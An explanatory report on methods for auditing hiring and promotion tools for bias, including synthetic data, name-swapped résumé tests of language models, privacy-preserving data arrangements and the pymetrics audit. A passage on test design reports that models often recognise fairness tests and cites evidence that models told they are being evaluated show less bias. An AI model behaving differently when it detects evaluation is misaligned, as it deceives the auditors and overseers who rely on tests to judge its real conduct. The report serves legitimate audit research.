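Suppose an employer's file gives each applicant's occupation and whether they have five years of unbroken employment, but not their gender. A public table gives gender by occupation. In a July 2025 study, Ramineni and colleagues combine sources of this kind. Applied to the employer's file, the method works like this:

1. Check that both sources define occupations the same way and describe similar people.
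2. Estimate how common each occupation is, averaging the two sources if they disagree.
3. Draw an occupation at random in those proportions.
4. Draw an employment record from the employer's applicants in that occupation.
5. Draw a gender using the public table's proportions for that occupation.
6. Repeat until there are thousands of artificial people, run the tool on them, and compare the selection rates.

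Steps 2 to 5 are a simple generative model, meaning a model that produces new records from estimated probabilities:

$$P(\text{record, occupation, gender}) = P(\text{occupation}) \times P(\text{record} \mid \text{occupation}) \times P(\text{gender} \mid \text{occupation})$$

This formula assumes that men and women in the same occupation are equally likely to have unbroken employment. Neither source can confirm this, because neither records both gender and employment history for the same person. More elaborate generators make a different assumption, but they all need one, because many different populations are consistent with the two sources.

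### How the assumption can hide or create a disparity

Suppose the tool selects everyone with unbroken employment, and 100 engineers and 100 clerks apply.

In the first case, each occupation has 50 male and 50 female applicants, and 30 of the men and 20 of the women have unbroken employment. The generator uses only the overall rate of unbroken employment in each occupation, which is 50%, so it gives unbroken employment to half the artificial men and half the artificial women.

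In the second case, 80 of the 100 engineers are men and 80 of the 100 clerks are women. Unbroken employment is more common among engineers (60) than among clerks (40), so the generator gives it to more men than women. In reality, 18 of the 20 women engineers have it, so women's overall rate equals men's.

| | Real men selected | Real women selected | Real impact ratio | Ratio in synthetic records |
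|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of men and women in each occupation | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Mostly male engineers, mostly female clerks | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

The synthetic records hide a real disparity in the first case and create a false one in the second. With this assumption, a large synthetic file gives the same ratio as weighting each real applicant by the gender mix of their occupation, so it has the same errors as the weighted estimates described earlier. But the synthetic file can mislead because it looks like better evidence. With a million synthetic records, the 95% interval for the first case would run from 0.996 to 1.004, although the true ratio is 0.67, because the interval reflects only the randomness of the generator.

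### Comparisons with real data

Ramineni and colleagues tested the method by splitting complete datasets into two files that shared one column. They built 18 synthetic datasets this way, trained models on the file without demographics, and compared the models' impact ratios on synthetic and real records. In the best set-ups, the two ratios differed by 0.000 for race in COMPAS, 0.002 for sex in Adult and 0.015 for sex in German Credit. The differences were larger for age. For race in Adult, the method did not outperform the two comparison methods, one of which used the complete data.

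These results are better than an employer should expect. One of the shared columns in Adult was "relationship", which often reveals a person's sex because its categories include husband and wife. In COMPAS, the shared columns were risk scores, which are closely related to the reoffending that the models predicted. Personnel files and census tables rarely share a column this informative. Both halves of each dataset also described the same population, whereas a census describes residents, not applicants.

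The size of the error also depends on how the study is set up. The error for sex in the German Credit data was more than ten times as large in the team's August 2025 study, which used fewer variables.

General quality scores do not show how large the error is. The synthetic columns in the July study matched the real ones closely, with average scores of 0.966 to 0.991 out of 1. But in the first engineers-and-clerks case, the synthetic file would have the right shares of women, engineers and unbroken records. Only the link between gender and unbroken employment would be wrong, and the auditor cannot check that link. Reporting the range of ratios consistent with both files is more honest than reporting the ratio from one synthetic file.

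### Differential privacy and small groups

Synthetic records are more trustworthy when someone who holds a complete file generates them to share, because they can then reproduce the real link between group and outcome. But a generator that copies the file too closely can compromise the privacy of real people, such as the only Black woman in a department.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on that risk. A procedure $M$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one person and any set of possible outputs $S$,

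$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P(M(D') \in S)$$

The number $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the protection. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, including one person's record can make any result at most about 11% more likely. The usual method is to add random noise to the counts from which the generator learns. The noise must be large enough to hide one person and is equally large for every count, so it distorts small groups far more than large ones.

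Suppose a generator learns from ten tables and has a total allowance of $\varepsilon = 1$, or 0.1 per table. Laplace noise, a common type, typically shifts each count by about 14. If the tool selected half of each group, this changes the selection rate by about 0.2 percentage points in a group of 5,000 people but by about 25 points in a group of 40, which makes the smager group's impact ratio meaningless. Generating more synthetic records does not help, because the generator learned from the distorted counts.

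If the auditor needs only selection rates, the owner should skip the synthetic file and use the whole allowance for the counts of selected and rejected people in each group. The error for the group of 40 then falls to about 2.5 points, less than the 8 points that chance alone would produce in a group that small. A synthetic copy is still useful for writing and testing the audit's code before the owner runs it on the real data.

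### Testing with constructed applicants

The use of constructed applicants comes from field experiments on employers. For a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively white names received about 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of roughly 3.2 percentage points, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). An experiment published in 2022, with about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies, found a gap of 2.1 points, according to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026).

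The same method works on software, and is easier there because the auditor can submit both versions of every résumé to the same tool. The auditor doesn't need to know anyone's real gender or race. Gao and colleagues gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles, identical except for the name, for real US job postings. The models answered "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

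Only the pairs with different answers show a preference. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. The standard test for paired answers, McNemar's test, compares the two counts:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|953 - 443| - 1)^2}{953 + 443} \approx 186$$

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. An audit of only 100 pairs with the same share of split answers would have a margin of error of nearly five percentage points and could easily miss a gap of this size.

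### Conflicting results for language models

Studies from 2024, most of which changed only a first name, disagreed about which groups language models favoured. Later studies have used more models and more realistic applications but still disagree.

Gao and colleagues found that the direction of the gaps had reversed since 2023. The table gives the gaps for five of the models they tested. A gap is positive if the model favoured white or male names and negative if it favoured Black or female names.

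| Model | Race gap, percentage points | Gender gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

The gaps smaller than 0.4 points were not significant after correction for the number of models tested. The largest gaps were 3.0 points in favour of Black names, for a small Llama model, and 5.8 points in favour of women, for Claude 3 Haiku. No model released since 2024 significantly favoured white or male names. But the study included only one model from 2023, so it is weak evidence about that generation.

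Realistic detail can reveal bias that a simple test misses. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested models including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, which were instructed not to discriminate. The models showed little bias in simple tests. When the prompt also named the company, described its culture or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points, consistently in favour of Black and female candidates.

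Salary estimates, by contrast, were higher for men. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary, once as a regular recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. The male version had the higher average in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. But besides name, title and pronouns, the versions also differed in how they described the applicant, with men called "decisive" and women "empathetic", for example. When the researchers gave both versions the same descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as a recruiter, but in only one of four acting as an HR expert. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old, so a current screening tool may behave differently.

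Removing names from résumés doesn't necessarily hide applicants' ethnicity or gender. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 4,100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore, signalling ethnicity and gender through languages, hobbies, activities and volunteering. Versions suggesting Chinese or Caucasian men ranked highest overall, and those suggesting Malay or Indian women ranked lowest. On average, the best and worst groups' success rates were six to seven percentage points apart. The researchers acknowledge that some of these signals could be relevant to a job. Membership of a robotics club, for example, may suggest technical interest. Yet when stated languages were the only difference, the Chinese version still won most often in all four models tested.

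In the Australian study *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026), nine models scored 620 résumés that all listed English as the only language. The models identified the intended ethnic background about 76% of the time from community activities and interests, but scores for minority and Anglo versions differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. Most of the models also shortlisted every candidate, so their impact ratios had to be 1.

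The most recent models in these studies also showed little bias. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests covering hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. Black names had an advantage of about 0.05 points on a five-point rating scale.

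In these results, the gap between groups varies with the model, the prompt and whether the output is an interview decision or a salary, so they do not support a general claim that language models favour one group. An auditor therefore has to test the employer's own tool, with its real prompt and job descriptions, and repeat the test when the vendor changes the model.

### Why matching résumés can miss disparate impact

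Auditors use constructed applicants to test for disparate treatment. If changing only the name changes the decision, the tool is treating people differently because of what the name signals. This matters even when the effect is small. If a tool selects 50% of the applications with male names and 48% of the same applications with female names, its impact ratio of 0.96 passes the four-fifths rule, but the name still changed some decisions. A court would also ask about the employer's intent, which the test cannot establish.

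The test can miss disparate impact because the matching removes the differences that cause it. The screener in the earlier example passes only people with unbroken employment, which 80 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women have. Both versions of a constructed résumé contain the same employment history, so the screener treats them alike. The test therefore shows no gap, although the impact ratio among real applicants is 0.75.

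In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) try to measure both effects with one dataset. They generated 60,884 artificial résumés for five occupations, using US survey data for education, state and years of experience, and official records for names. As in a real population, men and women in this dataset can differ in their qualifications. After a model scores the résumés, they estimate how much of the gap between groups comes through education and experience and how much through names and addresses. For example, if men score two points higher because of longer experience and women score two points higher because of their names, the overall gap is zero even though the tool reacts to gender.

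The researchers tested 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and attribute. In 53 of them, the gap depended on both qualifications and names or addresses. In six, a direct effect of gender or race and an indirect effect through the résumé's contents largely cancelled each other out. They also report direct effects in 49 of the 80 combinations where the résumé didn't state or show the attribute. That finding is doubtful, because those models were given only the résumé. The method groups rare categories together, so some of the "direct" effect may come from individual names.

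Like other synthetic records, *PopResume* has a hidden assumption, which is that first names depend only on gender and age. Distinctively Black first names are therefore no more common among its Black applicants than among its white ones, so an audit that uses it would tend to understate racial bias that operates through first names.

### How the test's design can mislead

**The choice of signal** affects the result. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different signals of the same group produced different average outcomes. Names suggest social class as well as race, and "Mrs." suggests marriage as well as gender. Language models also split uncommon words into pieces. In the name list used by *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), most of the names the model splits are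 from the Asian, Black and Hispanic groups, so an apparent effect of race could partly be an effect of splitting. An auditor should use many names per group and check whether one or two of them account for the result.

Every group's names also need to appear on the same résumés. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side tests, Black names seemed to lower ratings by 0.32 points because the groups' names had been put on different applications. On shared applications, the difference was 0.01.

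**Forcing a choice** between equal candidates can produce a very low impact ratio. When Chen and Xiao did not allow ties, they obtained a ratio of 0.39 relative to Anglo candidates. The models overwhelmingly chose whichever candidate came first and tended to prefer a more complete résumé. With ties allowed, seven of the nine models tied at least 94% of the pairs, and the disparity disappeared. Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 spurious, which is fair for a tool that scores candidates separately. If the employer's tool must rank equal candidates, the auditor should test it that way but present each pair in both orders.

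Averages can also hide larger penalties for some applicants. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) found little or no average penalty for women or people with Arabic-sounding names when Gemini 2.0 Flash scored freelancers. But minority candidates were penalized more when they also had a weaker reputation or only some of the required skills. A test that uses only excellent résumés would miss these larger penalties.

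**A model may recognise the test.** Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names and later asked what the request was for. In their own words, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also tied the candidates every time, but they did the same when candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are weak evidence that the models were hiding a preference. Whatever the reason for the ties, identical applications give no information about bias in this kind of ranking.

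Evidence from outside hiring is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In a donation task, *Value Leakage* (2026) found that telling models they were being evaluated greatly reduced their bias. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

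The safest response is to disguise the test. Vohra and Ravikiran mixed names across applications of different quality, so that each group had equally strong applications overall but no single request contained identical candidates. With this design, models identified it as a fairness test unprompted only 2% of the time. The auditor should also run two checks of the test. Comparing names from the same group should show no gap, and adding a known penalty to one group's results should produce a gap of about the expected size. If either check fails, a finding of "no bias" is weak evidence.

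### Test data in New York audits

New York City's Local Law 144 sometimes allows audits to use "test data", which the city defines as any audit data that did not come from real use of the tool. That definition is broad enough to include synthetic records, constructed applicants and much weaker substitutes.

Of the 44 published reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 16% (about seven) used test data, 75% used historical data, and the researchers could not identify the type of data in the other 9%. Some audits generated the applicants' scores with Python's random.uniform function, which returns any number in a chosen range with equal probability, instead of scoring the applicants with the tool. In a large pool, about half of each group will then score above the median, so every impact ratio will be close to 1 regardless of which tool is being audited.

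Other test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group. Gerchick and colleagues do not explain why, but matching résumés could easily have this effect. If an auditor submits the same 100 résumés once with men's names and once with women's, any tool that ignores names will select equal numbers of each and have an impact ratio of 1. The screener that requires unbroken employment would also have a ratio of 1. Constructed applicants are therefore a poor basis for a table of impact ratios, even when they are a good test for disparate treatment.

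One report based entirely on test data showed every result in green, for "clear", on a colour-coded dashboard. Before relying on such a report, a reader should ask whether the tool itself produced the scores, how the auditor assigned gender and race to the test applicants, and whether the test applicants' qualifications differ between groups in the same way as real applicants' do.

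## Arranging access so that no one sees both identity and outcome

Often, an HR department or survey firm already has people's answers about gender and race, while a vendor has the tool's decisions. To compute each group's selection rate, someone has to combine these records into a file that shows each person's group and the tool's decision about them. The table lists ways to limit who sees that file, from the simplest to the most technical.

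| Arrangement | Who holds what | What passes between them | What could leak | Main cost | Used on a workforce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate internal team | HR holds the answers, and the model team holds the decisions | Decisions go to HR, and totals come back | HR sees both, and managers can override the separation | Staff time | Yes |
| Outside custodian | The custodian holds answers under codes, and the employer holds names and decisions | Codes and decisions go out, and totals come back | Anyone who matches codes to names can identify people | A contract and a separate survey | Yes, for national pay statistics |
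| Auditor inside the company's systems | The company keeps all the data | Only findings leave | The auditor sees individual records | $104,465 for the pymetrics audit | Yes, on applicants' data |
| Secure multiparty computation | Two organisations each hold a scrambled share of every answer | Scrambled subtotals | Every answer, if the two collude | Specialist programming | Yes, for pay totals in Boston |
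| Aggregate-only queries | One organisation holds the complete file | Questions go in, and totals come out | Small groups and overlapping questions can expose people | Software and someone to check the results | Yes, in official statistics |

### A separate team or an outside custodian

If the employer uses a separate internal team, HR stores the demographic answers under applicant numbers. The model team sends HR the tool's decisions under the same numbers. HR matches the two lists and returns only the counts for each group. Many US employers could do this with existing staff, since their HR departments already compile workforce totals by race and sex.

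This hides the answers from the model team and hiring managers but not from HR, and it works only while the employer follows its own rule. The employer can make the rule harder to break by deleting the matched list after the count and logging each time someone opens the file.

Veale and Binns (2017), in *Fairer machine learning in the real world*, propose that a trusted third party hold the sensitive data instead. In hiring, each applicant could receive a code and give it to the third party along with their gender and race. The employer would then send the third party the codes and decisions without names. The third party could compute selection rates by group without knowing who the applicants were, and the employer would never learn anyone's group. According to Privacy International's *Three approaches to mitigating hidden bias in machine learning*, the third party in this proposal could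 also help build fairness constraints into a model.

*Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) objects that people must still trust the custodian, which hackers could break into, and that the developer must show the custodian the model. The risk of hacking is serious, although storing codes instead of names reduces the harm. The need to reveal the model matters less here, because an audit of selection rates needs only the model's decisions.

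Applicants may be more willing to answer demographic questions from an outsider than from an employer. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes an internal study by pymetrics, a vendor of game-based assessments. Pymetrics compared its own survey with the records of four clients, using data on about 40,000 people, and found that people were more likely to state their gender and race to pymetrics than to the employer. Pymetrics has an interest in this result, and differences in how each party asked could explain part of it, but the pattern held across all four clients and every demographic group.

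Public bodies can also act as custodians. The UK's Office for National Statistics has linked a survey of employees' earnings to census answers, which include ethnicity. Accredited researchers analyse the linked records in a secure setting, and staff check the results before release. Researchers can use these records to measure national pay gaps, but not to audit one employer's tool. In 2023, the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation studied intermediaries that could hold demographic data for bias checks and found few offering the service in the UK. A British employer that wants a custodian will probably have to arrange one itself, perhaps with a university or survey firm. In the United States, the EEOC voted in December 2026 to end its workforce reports, which leaves the regulator with less demographic data.

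### An auditor inside pymetrics

An auditor can also work inside the company's own systems, so that the data never leave. A team from Northeastern University led by Christo Wilson did this at pymetrics in summer 2020. Pymetrics set up a virtual machine for the auditors to use remotely, and they agreed to do all their analysis on it. The data linked each player's results to that player's stated gender and race but contained no names, so the auditors saw group and outcome without knowing whose they were.

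The auditors examined the program that pymetrics' data scientists used to build each client's model. They received a blank copy and seven completed ones, one with its full data. Pymetrics had picked five of the seven at random from recent work. The auditors assumed this material was representative, then watched a data scientist build and release a model to check that the process matched.

They tested whether pymetrics did what it claimed, which was to release only models that passed the four-fifths rule on a test set of past players with known gender and race. They found that:

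- The code calculated impact ratios correctly for two genders and five racial groups.
- The models did not use gender, race or obvious proxies such as zip codes as inputs.
- Manipulated training data could not get a biased model past the check. The auditors posed as a dishonest client and altered the data on its "high-performing" employees, but the program either refused to continue or produced a model that passed.
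- Nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from uploading an untested model. Pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable.
- Some racial groups had more missing game data than others, and pymetrics filled the gaps with typical values. Other ways of filling them did not materially change the impact ratios.

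The auditors' attempt to fool the system is the most valuable part of this audit, because outsiders can't run such a test from published figures. The auditors did not tell pymetrics in advance what they would try, so that the test would be realistic. The reliance on a checklist is less reassuring, because the software could have repeated the impact test automatically at upload.

### What the audit left out

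Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics passed, but they had agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or test combined groups such as Black women. Pymetrics had been interested in testing combined groups, but all parties agreed to leave them out because choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators did not recognise could have led to a legal dispute. New York's Local Law 144 now requires audits to cover these groups, so an audit with the same scope would not comply.

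The auditors did not examine models customised for particular clients, pymetrics' yearly checks on models already in use, or whether the games predict job performance. They also could not establish whether the people in the test set resembled later applicants. The test set contained only players who had chosen to state their gender and race, and most had applied to earlier clients for other jobs.

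This last gap may explain why Bommasani and colleagues, who examined decisions about actual applicants, later found adverse impact against Black applicants in about 11% of positions (82 of 772).

Pymetrics' own staff also published results for actual applicants, covering 60 models that the company built for 26 North American employers in 2019 and 2020. The models assessed about 400,000 candidates. On average, 85% of candidates answered the exit survey about gender and race. The table gives average impact ratios, weighted toward models with more candidates from the minority group. The study left out comparisons where that group made up less than 2% of a model's candidates.

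| Comparison | Models | Average impact ratio | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black to white | 52 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| Hispanic to white | 56 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Female to male | 60 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

The staff concluded that a model built to reduce disparate impact does reduce it. The averages are good, but each applicant is assessed by only one of the 60 models. If the Black–white ratios followed a bell curve with this average and standard deviation, about one model in ten would have a ratio below 0.8. That is close to the share of positions with adverse impact in the later outside study, so the company's favourable averages and the critical findings may describe much the same tool.

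Pooling everyone into one ratio hides variation between jobs. Harver, which bought pymetrics in 2022, reports selection rates of 0.540 for 119,242 women and 0.545 for 164,014 men, a ratio of 0.992. That ratio could result from equal treatment in every job, or from some jobs favouring men and others favouring women.

### Whether a company can pay for an independent audit

Under its contract with Northeastern University, pymetrics paid $104,465 for Wilson's audit, in three instalments. As in the later agreement with Bommasani and colleagues, pymetrics could review drafts but not change the findings, and the university had to delete the data promptly. Wilson also had to sign an agreement not to work for a competitor.

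Critics of company-funded audits object to their scope as well as their funding. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury argue in *A Silicon Valley love triangle* (2022) that developers often set the scope in advance, and they cite this audit as an example. They think an auditor should also ask whether playing games can reveal someone's suitability for a job at all. Wilson acknowledged in HR Brew's *What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022) that he did not feel entirely qualified to judge whether the games pick good workers.

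In the same article, Ryan Carrier, who runs ForHumanity, a nonprofit that offers training in AI auditing, called reports like those on pymetrics and HireVue "a consulting gig" because no independent standards or certified practitioners backed them. ForHumanity would benefit from demand for certification, but the two audits show how loosely vendors used the word "audit". Wilson's team tested code and data, whereas HireVue's bias auditors reviewed documents and interviewed people.

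The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) adds that nondisclosure agreements cover almost all audit reports and that companies don't have to fix what an auditor finds. Some companies never commission an audit. Cathy O'Neil, whose firm audited HireVue, said that companies' lawyers often turn her down because they are afraid of learning about a problem they can't fix. Another auditor, Rumman Chowdhury, had declined work when a company insisted on reviewing the audit before its release. The pymetrics contract included such a review.

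Wilson and colleagues reply that if only free audits counted as objective, people without other funding could not do them, and universities would be asking graduate students to do skilled work for nothing. To limit the conflict of interest, pymetrics paid the university instead of the auditors personally, and paid in full before the team delivered its findings. The team also published the contract, the budget and its report on Northeastern University's *Algorithm Audits* page, with one technical section removed at pymetrics' request. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the later academic paper, but according to a footnote, they did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

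Wilson, Mislove and colleagues describe the payments as "up-front" in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*. That is slightly generous, because the last third was due up to 30 days after the project ended. But the report was not due until 60 days after, so full payment was still due before the report.

These safeguards are a good answer to the suspicion that pymetrics paid for a favourable verdict, but they do not address the criticism of the audit's scope. A company that chooses the claim, the auditor and whether to be audited at all is likely to choose a claim it can meet. Publishing the scope lets readers see this, and pymetrics deserves credit for agreeing to it. However, auditing a vendor's own claim does not replace testing how the tool treats a particular employer's applicants.

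Readers should also check whether the auditor did the calculation itself. In BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023), another paid audit of pymetrics, the auditor states that its fee had no bearing on its decision. In its opinion, the testing and results "presented by Company" met the audit criteria. Such a review of the company's own testing is useful but gives less assurance than an independent calculation from the raw records.

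### Calculating a selection rate from secret shares

Secure multiparty computation lets organisations calculate a joint result without revealing their data to each other. Kilbertus and colleagues use secret sharing, which splits each person's answer into two numbers that are meaningless on their own.

Suppose six people apply for a job. The employer and an outside custodian both know whom the tool selected, but neither may learn anyone's gender. Each applicant's web browser converts their stated gender to 1 for a woman or 0 for a man, then picks a random digit from 0 to 9 and sends that digit to the custodian. The browser subtracts the digit from the 1 or 0, adds 10 if the result is negative, and sends the final number to the employer.

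| Applicant | Decision | Answer, known only to the applicant | Custodian's share | Employer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selected | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | Selected | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | Selected | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | Rejected | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 5 | Rejected | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | Rejected | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Each applicant's answer is the last digit of the sum of their two shares. For applicant 1, 7 + 4 = 11, so the answer is 1.

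The employer has only the 4. If applicant 1 is a woman, the random digit must have been 7, and if applicant 1 is a man, it must have been 6. The browser was equally likely to pick either, so the employer can't tell the applicant's gender from the 4. The custodian can't tell either, because it has only the random digit, which didn't depend on the applicant's answer.

The two organisations can still count the women:

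1. The employer adds its shares for the selected applicants, 4 + 7 + 2 = 13, and keeps the last digit, 3. The custodian does the same with 7 + 3 + 8 = 18 and keeps 8.
2. They exchange these subtotals. 3 + 8 = 11, which ends in 1, so the tool selected one woman.
3. They repeat this for all six applicants. The employer's shares add up to 28 and the custodian's to 35, so they exchange 8 and 5. 8 + 5 = 13, which ends in 3, so three applicants are women.

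The women's selection rate is 1/3. The tool selected three people in all, so it selected two of the three men, and the impact ratio is (1/3) / (2/3) = 0.5. Single digits work here because the counts are below 10. Kilbertus and colleagues use numbers up to 2⁶⁴, which is enough for any workforce.

Their full system also keeps the developer's model secret. A regulator holds the applicants' other details, the developer holds the model, and the two jointly check whether the model's decisions meet a fairness rule without either seeing anyone's protected attribute. If the model passes, the regulator keeps a digital fingerprint of it. A rejected applicant can later ask the regulator to confirm that the certified model would have made the same decision. A mismatch would reveal that the developer had swapped in another model.

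On five public datasets with 512 to 65,536 people, the check took less than a second on a laptop, excluding some preparatory computation. Training a fair model under encryption took between one minute and almost two hours. These times show that the calculation is fast enough for a large employer. But the datasets covered income, credit, bank marketing and policing, so the tests don't show how hard it is to get an employer, a vendor and a custodian to run it together.

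The Boston Women's Workforce Council has used secure computation to add up payroll data by gender and race from dozens of local employers without revealing any one employer's figures to the council or the other employers. This does not hide employees' gender or race from their own employer, which prepares the figures.

Secret sharing also has limits that encryption cannot remove. If the employer and the custodian combine their shares, they can read every answer, so the custodian should be an organisation with no reason to help the employer combine the shares. The method described by Kilbertus and colleagues assumes that both follow the procedure, but an employer could falsify the list of decisions. People who decline to answer are missing from an encrypted calculation, as they are from an ordinary one.

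### Why totals can still expose someone

Encryption protects the data during the calculation, but people can still learn private information from the result. In the six-applicant example, applicant 1 is a woman and knows that the tool selected her. When she learns that it selected only one woman, she knows that applicants 2 and 3 are men.

The same problem affects aggregate-only queries, in which the auditor never opens the file and receives only totals. Suppose a model rates 40 employees, and the employer hides the result for the smallest group:

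| Group | Employees | Rated high potential |
|---|---|---|
| White | 31 | 9 |
| Asian | 7 | 2 |
| Black | 2 | hidden |
| Total | 40 | 12 |

Anyone can calculate that 12 − 9 − 2 = 1, so one of the two Black employees was rated high potential. Each of them can work out the other's rating from their own. If the result had been 0 or 2, every colleague could work out both ratings.

The employer can fix this table by also hiding the number for Asian employees. The two hidden numbers then add up to 3, and the Black employees' count could be 0, 1 or 2. The employer could instead merge the two groups, but then the audit could not show how the tool treats each one separately.

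A minimum group size isn't enough to hide individual outcomes when the auditor can ask several questions. Suppose the system only reports on groups of ten or more. The auditor asks how many of a division's 21 Black employees were rated high potential and gets 6. The auditor then asks about only those who joined before March and gets 5 of 20. The one employee who joined later must have been rated high potential. Results for a large group can also reveal individual outcomes if everyone in it had the same result. If a table shows that the tool rejected all 30 Black applicants for a job, anyone who knows that a particular applicant is Black also knows that the tool rejected them.

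The data holder can prevent most of this by agreeing on which tables to release before the auditor sees any results, checking each new table against those already released, and rounding counts or adding random noise to them, as differential privacy does. But an employer with two Black employees in a division cannot publish a precise result for them and keep their ratings private. It can instead combine results from several divisions or years that used the same tool, or let a few people see the exact figures in confidence.

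### How LinkedIn, Airbnb and Apple divided the data

Technology companies have built systems that combine several of these arrangements, mostly to study their users. None of the three systems below measured how an employer treated its own applicants or staff.

LinkedIn's method is the closest to employment, because the company's software recommends jobs to members and members to recruiters. The method compares how LinkedIn's AI systems perform for different racial groups in the US, and company researchers published it in 2024 with sample measurements. It combines BISG estimates with a small survey in which members stated their own race. Secure two-party computation keeps individual estimates hidden, and the system adds noise to the results. The privacy protection is strong, but encryption does not make BISG more accurate, so the survey is just as important.

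Airbnb's Project Lighthouse, the study of users' apparent race mentioned earlier, concerns travel accommodation, not employment. An outside partner labeled apparent race from profile photos and first names without seeing the booking results. Airbnb had those results, but before attaching the partner's labels, it removed account details and made the records less specific so that each one matched several others. Its analysts could then compare groups without seeing which label belonged to which account.

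Airbnb reported that in 2021, guests perceived as white succeeded in 94.1% of attempts to book and guests perceived as Black in 91.4%. The impact ratio is 0.97, far above the four-fifths threshold, yet attempts by guests perceived as Black failed about 1.5 times as often (8.6% against 5.9%). An employer could copy Airbnb's division of labour but use applicants' own answers instead of photographs.

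Apple's example is also outside employment. The company wanted to check whether its identity verification worked equally well for different groups when people in some US states added a driving licence to the iPhone's Wallet app. It used federated statistics, in which each phone does part of the calculation and sends a noisy contribution, and Apple sees only the combined totals. This method suits data already on people's devices, but a hiring tool's decisions are on the employer's or vendor's servers, so an employer would find a custodian or secret shares easier to use.

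## Auditing promotion, performance and training models

Gender and race data are missing less often for employees than for job applicants. Most employers record their staff's gender for tax or pension purposes, and for decades larger US employers had to count their staff by race every year. But the vendors and researchers who build models of careers, performance and training rarely see this data. Auditors of internal decisions also work with smaller groups than auditors of hiring do, and the employer's earlier decisions determined who is in those groups.

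| System | What it predicts | Records it learns from | Who belongs in the denominator | Disparity to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion or career forecast | Who will move up, or into which job | Job histories, education, past promotions | Everyone the tool ranked for that round | Share of each group put forward or promoted |
| Turnover forecast | Who will leave within a set period | Job histories, past departures | All staff the tool scored | Share of each group that gets a retention bonus or loses a job because of the score |
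| Performance model | An employee's next rating | Managers' past ratings, output, monitoring data | All staff the tool rated | Share of each group above the cutoff for pay or promotion |
| Training recommender | Who should take which course | Past courses, skills, job histories | Eligible staff for offers, and people with a place for completion | Access, completion and benefit, each measured separately |

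### Who counts as eligible for promotion

In a hiring audit, the pool is mostly determined by who applies, but in a promotion audit the auditor has to choose the pool, and that choice can decide the result. Suppose an employer has 200 men and 200 women on staff, and 100 of the men and 50 of the women work in the grade below a set of vacancies. Managers nominate 50 of those men and 15 of those women. A tool ranks the nominees, and the employer promotes 20 men and 6 women.

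| Denominator | Men's promotion rate | Women's promotion rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Everyone in the grade below | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Nominees only | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The tool ranked only the nominees, so its own ratio is 1.00. The disparity comes from the managers, who nominated half the men in the grade but only 30% of the women. An employer that audits only the software would report no disparity, even though the whole process promotes women at three-fifths the rate of men. If the tool had scored everyone in the grade, it would be responsible for the 0.60 ratio. The all-staff figure also reflects whom the employer hired and promoted in earlier years, so it describes the workforce but is a poor test of this round.

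The auditor should test eligibility rules separately. A rule that requires 24 unbroken months in a grade, for example, excludes people whose parental leave interrupted that period, so they are missing from the candidate count. The auditor should ask for a list of everyone in the grade and calculate the disparate impact ratio with and without those the rule excluded.

### Forecasts that repeat past promotions

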